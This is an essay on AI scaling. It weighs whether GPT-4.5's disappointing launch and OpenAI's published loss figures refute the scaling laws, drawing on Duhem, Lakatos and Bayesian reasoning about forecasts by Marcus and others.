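OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost 22.5 cents with GPT-4.5 and 1 cent with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was only two and a half times as expensive as the original GPT-4, which cost $30 and $60 at launch, so its price was shocking mostly because OpenAI's other models had become so much cheaper.

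tmychow puts o3-mini at a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's price. That ratio applies to single tokens, and a reasoning model produces many more of them. If o3-mini wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its 500-token answer, the request above would cost about 2.6 cents at its launch prices, roughly a ninth of what GPT-4.5 cost. For mathematics, where o3-mini was also far more accurate, there was still no reason to pay for the larger model.

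*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported at the launch that OpenAI was still evaluating whether to offer the model to developers long term. On 14 April 2025, a month and a half after the release, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API that July. It pointed developers to GPT-4.1, which it released the same day at a small fraction of the price. GPT-4.1 scores almost the same on Epoch AI's index (137.5).

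GPT-4.5 failed commercially as a product for developers, and anyone who forecast that its gains would be too small for its price can fairly count that forecast as correct. The withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the gains existed, because a company would also withdraw a model that was exactly as good as expected from its compute if it could sell something equally good for much less.

### OpenAI's loss chart

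The training team discussed loss at length in April 2025. According to a Weights & Biases summary, the team kept its internal test code out of the training data. The team said that "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce" and that data had become the bottleneck. It estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn the same things. The summary includes no loss figures and no information on whether GPT-4.5 matched the scaling law's prediction.

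Pachocki published OpenAI's internal record of loss in a post on 22 November 2026. He wanted AI companies to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress and released the record as a first step, although it would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The post's chart plots the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on the company's held-out code against the models' dates. overfeed.news quotes the post's approximate values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The value for GPT-4.5 comes from the chart and is about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki.

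| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Fall in log-perplexity since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 0.028 |

Small differences in loss compound because they apply to every token. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, which makes each correct token about 3.5% more probable on average. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that makes the exact passage about 30 times (e^3.4) as probable.

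The chart is limited as evidence because it has no compute axis and covers only code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as something developers adjust, and a model trained on more code would do better on this test without being better at anything else. According to oaoage, Kaplan likewise warns that developers can change the figure through the training set-up and the format of the evaluation. A coding test may also barely reflect the strengths reviewers saw in GPT-4.5, such as its writing and general knowledge.

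OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is also small. This matters less for comparisons between models, because OpenAI scored all of them on the same text, and an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss. But a small sample from one company's repository may still happen to suit some models better than others.

OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to another with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, that alone would raise the average loss per token.

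Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the chart's shape, with its long flat stretch before the steep drop of 2026, is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts it but considers it possible. An uncorrected change of tokenizer could produce part of the flat stretch by raising every value from GPT-4o onwards. It could not easily produce the later drop, which gw has suggested came from OpenAI's delayed return to larger pre-training runs. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is probably the least affected by these problems, since both models came after the tokenizer change. Between those two models, the loss fell by 0.028.

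### Lower than before, or on the curve?

The loss claim predicts a specific loss for a given amount of compute, so a lower loss than before is not enough to confirm it. The GPT-4 technical report compared that model with a fitted curve, but OpenAI has not published the same graph with GPT-4.5 added.

An outsider can attempt a substitute by drawing a power law through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and extending it to ten times GPT-4's compute. The result depends on GPT-3.5's compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed either. If GPT-3.5 used about as much as GPT-3, GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times more. But the training team's rule is that compute grows a hundredfold with each whole version number, which would make the half step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 tenfold. The table shows the predictions for GPT-4.5 under each assumption, with no floor and with an assumed floor of 0.5.

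| Increase in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Predicted loss, no floor | Predicted loss, floor of 0.5 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| 10× | 0.836 | 0.843 | 0.876 |

On the first assumption, GPT-4.5 landed almost exactly on the curve. On the second, it achieved less than half of the improvement predicted by a curve without a floor, and about half of that predicted by a curve with one. A higher floor can't explain this shortfall, because three models at equal tenfold steps would fit one power law only if the floor were about 0.85, and OpenAI has since reported losses below 0.8.

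A change in tokenizer could explain the shortfall, however. Suppose that GPT-4.5's tokenizer cut the test code into 4% fewer tokens than GPT-4's did, and that OpenAI didn't correct for this. Converted back to the older tokens, GPT-4.5's loss would be 0.876 × 0.96, or about 0.84, as in the second row. An unnoticed 4% difference in token count is therefore enough to make a success look like a serious shortfall.

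Better methods complicate the comparison in the other direction. OpenAI had two years after GPT-4 to improve its training. If those improvements lowered the loss at any given amount of compute, GPT-4.5 should have been below the old curve, and merely reaching it would be slightly disappointing. But if good data was running short, the loss expected from the old curve would have been too low, because the curve assumes that data grows along with the model.

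The published evidence supports the claim that loss kept falling when OpenAI trained a larger model, which contradicts forecasts that it would stop completely. Raschka's conclusion that pre-training was not plateauing is consistent with this. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4.5 met the loss prediction or missed it by half, so the evidence doesn't confirm that prediction.

Sceptics can't claim the shortfall as a result either, because whether it appears depends on what is assumed about GPT-3.5. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing three relative compute figures and saying whether it corrected for the tokenizers.

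### Was the step smaller than expected?

In an online discussion after the release of GPT-5, Ord said he had no reason to think that loss had departed from the scaling law's trend, but he argued that people were getting less from the improvements in loss. He recalled that when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, it astonished people inside and outside OpenAI, and researchers needed entirely new benchmarks to test it. He saw nothing like that with GPT-4.5, which seemed to him to have climbed "about half of one benchmark", and leaks suggested that OpenAI had also hoped for more.

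Ord explained how this could happen by imagining a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Each tenfold increase in nursery rhymes would lower the model's loss without making it more useful. He suggested that GPT-4 had already learned from most of the books ever written, and that more Reddit comments would not add much.

His opponent asked why, if GPT-4.5 was off trend, nobody could name an objective benchmark that showed it. The opponent said that it had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, and that OpenAI had then put its money into reinforcement learning because the gains were cheaper, which didn't mean that pre-training had stopped working. The opponent accepted that more average internet text brings diminishing practical returns, but complained that people often mistake this for the much stronger claim that all training has hit a barrier.

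Ord answered that benchmarks don't stay useful long enough for such comparisons, because models go from guessing to near-perfect scores and researchers move on to harder tests. He called the evidence subjective and disputable, but didn't think the burden of proof lay mainly on those who had seen a smaller jump.

The tenfold rise in SWE-bench score is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a rise is possible only from a low starting score, such as 4%. The score also depends heavily on the software that lets a model search and edit files. Ord's impression also has a weakness, because how much a model astonishes people depends on what they were using before it, and by February 2025 they had used GPT-4o and o1. On Epoch AI's scores, which don't rely on impressions, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was only slightly smaller than the previous one. If the earlier improvement took a hundred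 times the compute and the later one only ten, GPT-4.5 gained more per tenfold increase in compute.

Ord's argument about post-training was better. OpenAI had improved the original GPT-4 a good deal after its release by training it further. If GPT-4.5 got the same treatment, some of its lead over the March 2023 GPT-4 came from post-training, and the extra compute added less. If it didn't, Ord asked why OpenAI would neglect its most expensive model ever unless it thought the model wasn't very good. And if a reasoning version would have been too slow or too costly to run, he counted that as a serious flaw of scaling up.

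GPT-4o gives a rough idea of how much post-training affects these scores. Its loss was nearly the same as GPT-4's, yet its November 2024 version scored 3.2 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5, released three months later, scored another 8.3 points higher and had a clearly lower loss. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had post-training of similar quality, most of GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 came with the larger pre-training run. That assumption is questionable because OpenAI used some new post-training techniques on GPT-4.5.

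GPT-4.5 improved a great deal on factual knowledge and also improved on mathematics and science, so the capability claim held, as far as we can tell from comparing models with imperfectly matched post-training. Ord's remaining objection concerns how much more useful a model becomes for a given reduction in loss, which the capability claim doesn't specify. OpenAI's promise of novel capabilities with every order of magnitude of compute had less support. At launch, GPT-4.5 scored higher on things GPT-4o could already do to some extent, and OpenAI named no task that had become possible for the first time.

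### Reasoning models and the sufficiency claim

The figures that oaoage takes from Kaplan allow a direct comparison between a larger pre-training run and more reinforcement learning. They are measured on AECI, a capability index separate from Epoch AI's.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss, because its gain came from reinforcement learning and from reasoning before it answered. These results are evidence against the view that larger pre-training runs were the best use of money in early 2025. They don't refute the sufficiency claim, since no single disappointing model could, and a defender who counts reinforcement learning as scaling could even cite o1 as support.

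### The hallucination rate and the sceptics

Marcus had predicted that the gains from scaling would run out and that pure scaling would not solve hallucinations. The fall in the SimpleQA hallucination rate from 61.8% to 37.1% is a large gain on the kind of error he had emphasised, so it counts against the view that returns had already run out by February 2025. But GPT-4.5 still gave false answers to more than a third of these hard factual questions, so his second forecast held.

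Marcus's prediction passed this test, but the test was easy. OpenAI had promised only "fewer hallucinations", and an optimist who expected steady progress would also have predicted a hallucination rate between GPT-4o's and zero. The result would have refuted Marcus if he had predicted that the rate would stay above 50%, or an optimist who had predicted that it would fall below 10%.

The practical worry behind the forecast is more serious than the result alone suggests, because scaling could steadily lower the hallucination rate and still leave it too high for many uses. GPT-4.5's rate of 37.1% was 0.6 times GPT-4o's. If every further tenfold increase in compute multiplied the rate by 0.6 again, reaching about 1% would take seven more increases, or ten million times the compute. This calculation isn't a forecast, because two models don't establish a trend and these two differed in more than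 compute. A model can also lower its rate without learning more facts, by declining to answer when it doesn't know, and a model that always did so would have a rate of zero at any size. o1 knew fewer of SimpleQA's answers than GPT-4.5 but declined to answer about 9% of the questions, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4.5.

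## What a disappointing model can and cannot refute

The theory of scaling yields a prediction about GPT-4.5 only when combined with assumptions about how OpenAI built the model and how people judged it. The fact that GPT-4.5 was not a leap therefore doesn't prove the theory false, because any of those assumptions may be wrong instead.

### Why a failed prediction has several suspects

Pierre Duhem described this problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). One of his examples was Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and many physicists concluded that light does not consist of particles. Duhem objected that the prediction also depended on assumptions about the forces between the water and the particles. Foucault had shown that the theory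 and these assumptions could not all be true, but a physicist could have kept the idea that light consists of particles and changed the assumptions about the forces.

Suppose that a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A₁ to A₅ together entail an observation O. If O is false, at least one of the six statements is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine took the point further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this problem the Duhem-Quine problem.

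Duhem did not think every response to a failed prediction was equally reasonable. Jean-Baptiste Biot had long defended the particle theory but gave it up after Foucault's experiment, and Duhem credited this to Biot's good sense, since logic did not require it. But good sense is hard to check, and people in a dispute tend to think their own side has more of it. It helps to look for evidence about each assumption that is independent of the disappointing result. For example, anyone who blames GPT-4.5's reception on a shortage of data should be able to point to some other sign that data was short.

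### Five assumptions about GPT-4.5

People who expected a leap relied on the loss claim, that more compute would lower the loss, and the capability claim, that lower loss would bring abilities users would notice. They also needed five assumptions, each with its own rival explanation.

| Assumption | Explanation if it was false | Evidence that would support that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had enough good data | The larger model had too little left to learn from | Better data lowers the loss of later models |
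| The training run was sound | Bugs or poor settings wasted compute | A later run of the same size reaches a much lower loss |
| GPT-4.5 had post-training comparable to its rivals' | The rivals had more or better reinforcement learning | Models with the same loss get very different scores |
| Benchmarks register the gain | GPT-4.5 improved in ways the tests don't measure | Users find large improvements where scores barely move |
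| People compared it with a suitable model | They compared it with recent models instead of GPT-4 | The size of the jump depends on the comparison |

If all five were true, the theory is wrong. The best evidence of this would be a series of well-trained models, built with the same methods and increasing amounts of compute, that stopped improving.

If each of the five assumptions had an independent 90% chance of being true, there was a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all of them were. Even someone who was certain of the theory, but thought one false assumption would prevent the leap, should therefore have put the chance of no leap at 41%. OpenAI's promise of novel capabilities with every order of magnitude of compute did not allow for that chance.

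The launch scores showed GPT-4.5's gain in factual knowledge, so the benchmarks at most missed qualities such as good writing. The choice of comparison model mattered more, since GPT-4.5 was far ahead of GPT-4 but barely ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Evidence about data, the training run and post-training came later.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was probably the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers the explanation that additional money had become much better spent on post-training, whereas a sceptic could take the drop in compute as an admission that larger pre-training runs no longer worked.

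Until the techniques behind reasoning models appeared around September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million and tripling the pre-training another $400 million, so a company could get the same gain for a hundredth of the price. Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance, which would lower the total cost in the example from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI bases the tenfold saving on limited data and warns that it varies between benchmarks.

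OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model. Developers also have to run many experiments and collect suitable tasks first. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

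This saving could not last. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, the two would be equal after eight months, and tripling post-training compute would then be expensive too. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good data or of tasks for reinforcement learning prevented it.

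The explanation is plausible, but it relies on outsiders' estimates of costs and motives. If GPT-4.5's training run had gone badly, OpenAI would also have had good reason not to spend more on the model. GPT-5's smaller training run is consistent with both explanations, so we can't use it to decide between them. It does show that a company can stop enlarging its pre-training runs without having lost faith in them.

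Comparisons of training compute can also mislead. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, but OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI also raises the possibility of using a larger model to generate training text for a smaller one. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 this way for GPT-5, some of GPT-4.5's compute arguably counts toward GPT-5 as well.

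### The same loss and 22 points more

The pre-training losses published in 2026 give better evidence about post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Anthropic's comparison of GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The two models had nearly the same pre-training loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index AECI. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. oaoage reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

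GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3, and had a lower pre-training loss than both. Readers will conclude that the larger pre-training run helped if they compare it with GPT-4o, and may conclude that it was a waste if they compare it with o3. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points despite having the same pre-training loss, so GPT-4.5's deficit against o3 is very weak evidence about its pre-training. Of the five rival explanations, unequal post-training therefore has the strongest support, at least for GPT-4.5's poor showing against reasoning models. It is a weaker explanation of why people found the improvement over GPT-4o underwhelming.

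It is also uncertain whether reinforcement learning made the reasoning models better. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies spent more compute on each answer. Progress sped up at about that time on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, but not on the fourth, an index based on the programming test WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. A sceptic could fairly answer that a general improvement in intelligence should have raised scores there too.

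These figures don't show how good GPT-4.5 would have been with o3's training. Adding o3's 22 points to GPT-4.5's score would give 159, but there is no reason to think the gains are additive. A better base model might gain more from reinforcement learning, or it might gain less because it already has some of the abilities that reinforcement learning brings.

### Loss after GPT-4.5

The later losses are also evidence about the theory itself. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out its latest internal model. In their fit, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend, and Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times.

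The slower rate, 0.022 a year, is an average that fits no part of the earlier period well. At that rate, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. After GPT-4, the loss barely changed until GPT-5.3, except in GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 was only about level with GPT-4.5.

At the end of 2025, someone could easily have concluded from this chart that pre-training had plateaued, but only with the auxiliary assumption that OpenAI had been scaling it up successfully all along. gw rejects that assumption and attributes the apparent plateau to two years of failed attempts to scale up. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw then estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months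 after Spud. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply its accumulated research and use its growing supply of chips for one or more larger runs. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

The same chart could also be read more dramatically, as a sign that pre-training research has become permanently faster. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once the company's backlog of research and chips is used up, whereas if the acceleration is lasting, the loss should keep falling at the faster pace.

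Anthropic's loss curve allows an early check of gw's reading. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so readers can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that the change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This favours gw's reading, since a company that never fell behind should show less of a sudden drop. But OpenAI's catching up can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, if it did, so there may have been a general acceleration too.

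gw's account also makes it more plausible that something went wrong with GPT-4.5, because OpenAI released the model in the middle of those two difficult years. It can't have gone completely wrong, however. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-5.2, which came out about ten months later.

### More compute or better methods

The later losses refute the claim that pre-training has plateaued, if that means that no later model would have a clearly lower loss than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, and OpenAI has reported about 0.76 for a later model. A narrower claim survives, which is that adding compute alone pays less and less, even after allowing for the decline that the scaling law predicts. Better methods also lower the loss, and the scaling law can include them as a factor m:

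L = E + (C₀/(mC))^a

Here m is 1 for the methods used when the curve was fitted, and 10 for methods that reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute. The loss depends only on the product mC. A company would therefore get the same loss from a hundred times the compute with the old methods, ten times the compute with methods ten times as efficient, or the original compute with methods a hundred times as efficient. These cases would look the same on a chart of loss by date.

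The formula does imply that mC started to grow much faster in 2026, when the yearly fall in loss became seven times larger. If mC had kept growing by the same factor every year, the reducible loss would have shrunk by the same proportion every year, so the yearly fall would have become gradually smaller.

A power law through the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of how much compute the fall to 0.76 would have taken with unchanged methods, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. As before, the estimate depends on how much more compute GPT-4 used than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

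| Increase in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4.5's loss | Compute needed for a loss of 0.76, no floor | The same, with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | On the curve | 1,900 times GPT-4.5's | 13,000 times GPT-4.5's |
| 10× | Well above the curve | 14 times GPT-4.5's | 36 times GPT-4.5's |

According to Epoch AI, the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 17-fold in the 21 months between GPT-4.5's release and OpenAI's publication of the losses.

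The table therefore leaves two consistent accounts. In the first row, GPT-4.5 performed exactly as the scaling law predicted, and without much better methods, nobody could have afforded the compute needed for the later fall in loss. In the second row, GPT-4.5 fell short, perhaps because of poor data or a flawed run, and a later model with about 14 times its compute could have returned to the old curve. The second account would support scaling only if OpenAI's methods had not improved at all since GPT-4. If they had improved, the extra compute must have contributed less than the curve predicts.

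Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, writes in his reply to OpenAI that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than half of the 2.5 × 10²⁶ that outsiders estimate for GPT-4.5. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Anthropic's compute have typically been too high, so the estimate for GPT-4.5 may be too high as well.

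This is strong evidence against the view that progress depends only on the size of the training run. It doesn't show that larger runs no longer improve models. A company with better algorithms could still get the gain the scaling law predicts by using them with ten times the compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He is also discussing capabilities, which depend partly on reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from his statement how much of the fall in pre-training loss came from algorithms.

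In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) measure the effects of better data and better training recipes separately. They collected a published recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare losses, because models trained on different data may do better or worse on a given text for reasons unrelated to ability. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 model with about a 44th of the compute.

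If a shortage of data held back GPT-4.5, the shortage may not be permanent. Ilya Sutskever's remark that there is only one internet concerned the quantity of text, but Patel and Han found large gains from collecting and filtering text better. Their experiment can't show that better text would have helped GPT-4.5, since their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 25 million times fewer than GPT-4.5 is estimated to have used. A small model can train on only the best text available, while a very large one may need nearly all of it, so filtering could help the large model much less.

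To find out whether more compute alone still lowers loss as predicted, a company would have to train several models of different sizes with the same data and methods and publish their losses. The plot of loss against compute that Raschka has asked for would not answer this if it included models from different years, because the methods would have changed too. Companies often train a series of small models before a large one, so OpenAI and Anthropic may well have these figures already.

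### When a repair is legitimate

When a prediction fails, supporters of a theory can always blame an auxiliary assumption, and sometimes they are right to. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to explain when this is justified. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a hard core of claims that its supporters don't give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail.

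In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also deviated from the theory's prediction, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, later called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it. In 1915, Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity, a new theory of gravity.

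Le Verrier made the same kind of repair both times, so nobody could have told the good one from the bad one by its form. Lakatos asked whether a repair predicts something new, beyond the failure it was made to explain, and whether at least some of those predictions come true. He called a research programme progressive if its repairs do this, and degenerating if its supporters only explain away one failure after another. He also wanted repairs to follow from the programme's central idea, so that supporters couldn't rescue it by borrowing whatever works.

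### From pre-training to reasoning models

Before 2024, "scaling" usually meant pre-training. After the reports about Orion, many supporters pointed to reasoning models as proof that scaling still worked. This can look evasive to a sceptic such as Marcus, because the supporters had changed what they meant by the word.

The new version did, however, make the risky prediction that models would improve greatly with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, even if their pre-training loss stayed the same. o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o is a clear success for that prediction. The timing also favours the optimists, because OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, two months before the public heard that Orion had disappointed people. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in its own index to April 2024, five months before o1, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. The 40% speed-up in METR's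 measure of how long a task models can complete fits the arrival of reasoning models better, because Epoch AI dates it to October 2024.

Whether the repair also follows from the programme's central idea depends on what that idea was. If it was that general learning methods keep improving with more compute, then reinforcement learning belongs to the programme and the shift was progressive. If it was that a large enough next-token predictor would become a general intelligence, then optimists abandoned their hard core but kept using its name. Marcus has a good case against anyone who held the second view and now cites o3 as confirmation of it. That case doesn't apply to supporters who had always expected several methods to contribute.

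Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 defends scaling in a way that could be proved wrong. It explained GPT-5's smaller training run, which was awkward for scaling, and predicted that companies would return to larger runs when post-training became expensive. The drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 fits that prediction, although better methods could also have caused it. Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 is a sharper test, but checking it requires OpenAI's compute figures. By contrast, supporters make no testable prediction if they credit scaling with every improvement, whether it came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or a better algorithm.

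### From a wall to "not yet reliable"

Sceptics have made a similar move. In 2022 Marcus warned that deep learning was hitting a wall. More than three and a half years later, he wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that he had repeatedly said the key issue was that these systems "would never be reliable enough". He wrote that even with more data, they would have trouble with hallucinations, reasoning and unusual cases.

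Marcus did not invent this theme after the event, since truthfulness and reasoning were already among his examples in 2022. But continued improvement counts against the claim of a wall, which is about a trend, while a claim that models are unreliable is about a level and can be true despite any improvement that falls short of an unstated standard. A sceptic who retreats from "wall" to "not yet reliable" is therefore making a claim that is harder to refute. "Not yet" is also weaker than Marcus's "never", because it allows that the next model may be reliable.

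The sceptics' repair would be progressive if it predicted something that optimists did not expect. One candidate is that models would do much worse in ordinary work than their benchmark results suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) examines how long a task AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

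These figures favour the sceptics' emphasis on reliability, and they provide a quantity that future forecasts could use. They are less useful for confirming Marcus's earlier forecast, because he had not said how large the gap would be or when it should stop growing. Part of the gap may also come from the extrapolation, since the benchmark figures are estimates derived from another index. A large gap also doesn't mean that models aren't improving. OpenAI's internal figure grew between June and October 2026, though much more slowly than the forecasts Naam criticises implied.

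The Duhem-Quine problem applies to the sceptics' evidence too. Marcus cites an MIT study in which 95% of companies were seeing little return on generative AI. Unreliable models would explain that result, but so would badly chosen projects, untrained staff or too little time. Sceptics can't assume that poor models explain the low returns, any more than optimists can assume that poor post-training explains GPT-4.5's reception.

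Lakatos would also ask whether the sceptics' programme has produced anything new. Marcus recommends systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, models of the world and reasoning about causes. He could predict that such a system will beat a pure language model with the same compute on a named test of reliability. But without a definition of a hybrid system, both sides can claim the same success. For example, when a language model writes a mathematical proof and a conventional program checks it, optimists can credit the model and sceptics can credit the checker.

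One weakness of Lakatos's test is that it sets no deadline. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that a declining programme may always recover, so nobody can use the test to decide when to give up. Lakatos accepted that people could reasonably stay with a programme that was doing badly, as long as they were open about its record. The optimists' record includes a model that former employees say OpenAI had meant to call GPT-5, and Marcus's includes his suggestion that deep learning might already be near its limits, which he made a year before the release of a model he later called "vastly better" than GPT-3.

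## How much a correct forecast of failure supports the theory behind it

A disappointing model can make a theory of scaling less probable and a rival more probable, though it can't refute the theory on its own. How much the probabilities change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. If the ratio is 1, the observation favours neither.

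### A disappointing launch and a loss off the curve

Suppose that just before GPT-4.5 came out, someone thought there was a 30% chance that the scaling law had broken, meaning that larger models no longer reached the predicted loss. All the probabilities here are invented. If the law had broken, a disappointing launch was 90% likely. If the law held, a disappointing launch was still 60% likely, because the model was expensive and had to compete with reasoning models.

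In 1,000 such situations, the law has broken in 300, and 270 of those end in a disappointing launch. It holds in the other 700, and 420 of those also end in one. So the law has broken in 270 of the 690 disappointing launches, or about 39%. GPT-4.5's reception should have raised this person's belief that the law had broken from 30% to about 39%.

A loss clearly off the curve would have been much stronger evidence. Suppose such a loss was 90% likely if the law had broken but only 5% likely if the law held, because only a bug or a measurement error would then have produced it. The same calculation gives 270 cases in which the law had broken and 35 in which it held, so the belief that it had broken rises to about 89%.

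| Observation | Probability if the law broke | Probability if the law held | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the law broke, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing launch | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Successful launch | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Loss off the curve | 90% | 5% | 18 | 89% |
| Loss on the curve | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 4% |

Most of the argument about the launch depends on the 60% estimate of how likely a disappointment was if the law held. Someone who put that chance at 30% would end up 56% confident in the theory behind the forecast, while someone who put it at 90% would stay at 30%. Marcus and his critics could therefore agree that GPT-4.5 was a disappointment and still disagree about what it was evidence for.

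OpenAI eventually published GPT-4.5's loss, but whether that loss is on the curve depends on how much more compute GPT-4 used than GPT-3.5. If it used a hundred times as much, GPT-4.5 was on the curve, and the belief that the law broke should fall from 30% to 4%. If it used ten times as much, GPT-4.5 was well off the curve, and the belief should rise to 89%. Someone who finds both equally likely should stay at 30%, because the likelihood ratio is 1: the published loss was as probable if the law broke (half of 10% plus half of 90%) as if it held (half of 95% plus half of 5%).

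### Mayo's severe tests

Deborah Mayo thinks a high likelihood ratio is not enough. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she requires that a hypothesis agree with the data and that it would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. In the example, the launch was not a severe test of the claim that the law has broken, which passes if the launch disappoints. If the claim were false, it would have had a 40% chance of failing that test, compared with a 95% chance of failing the test of loss.

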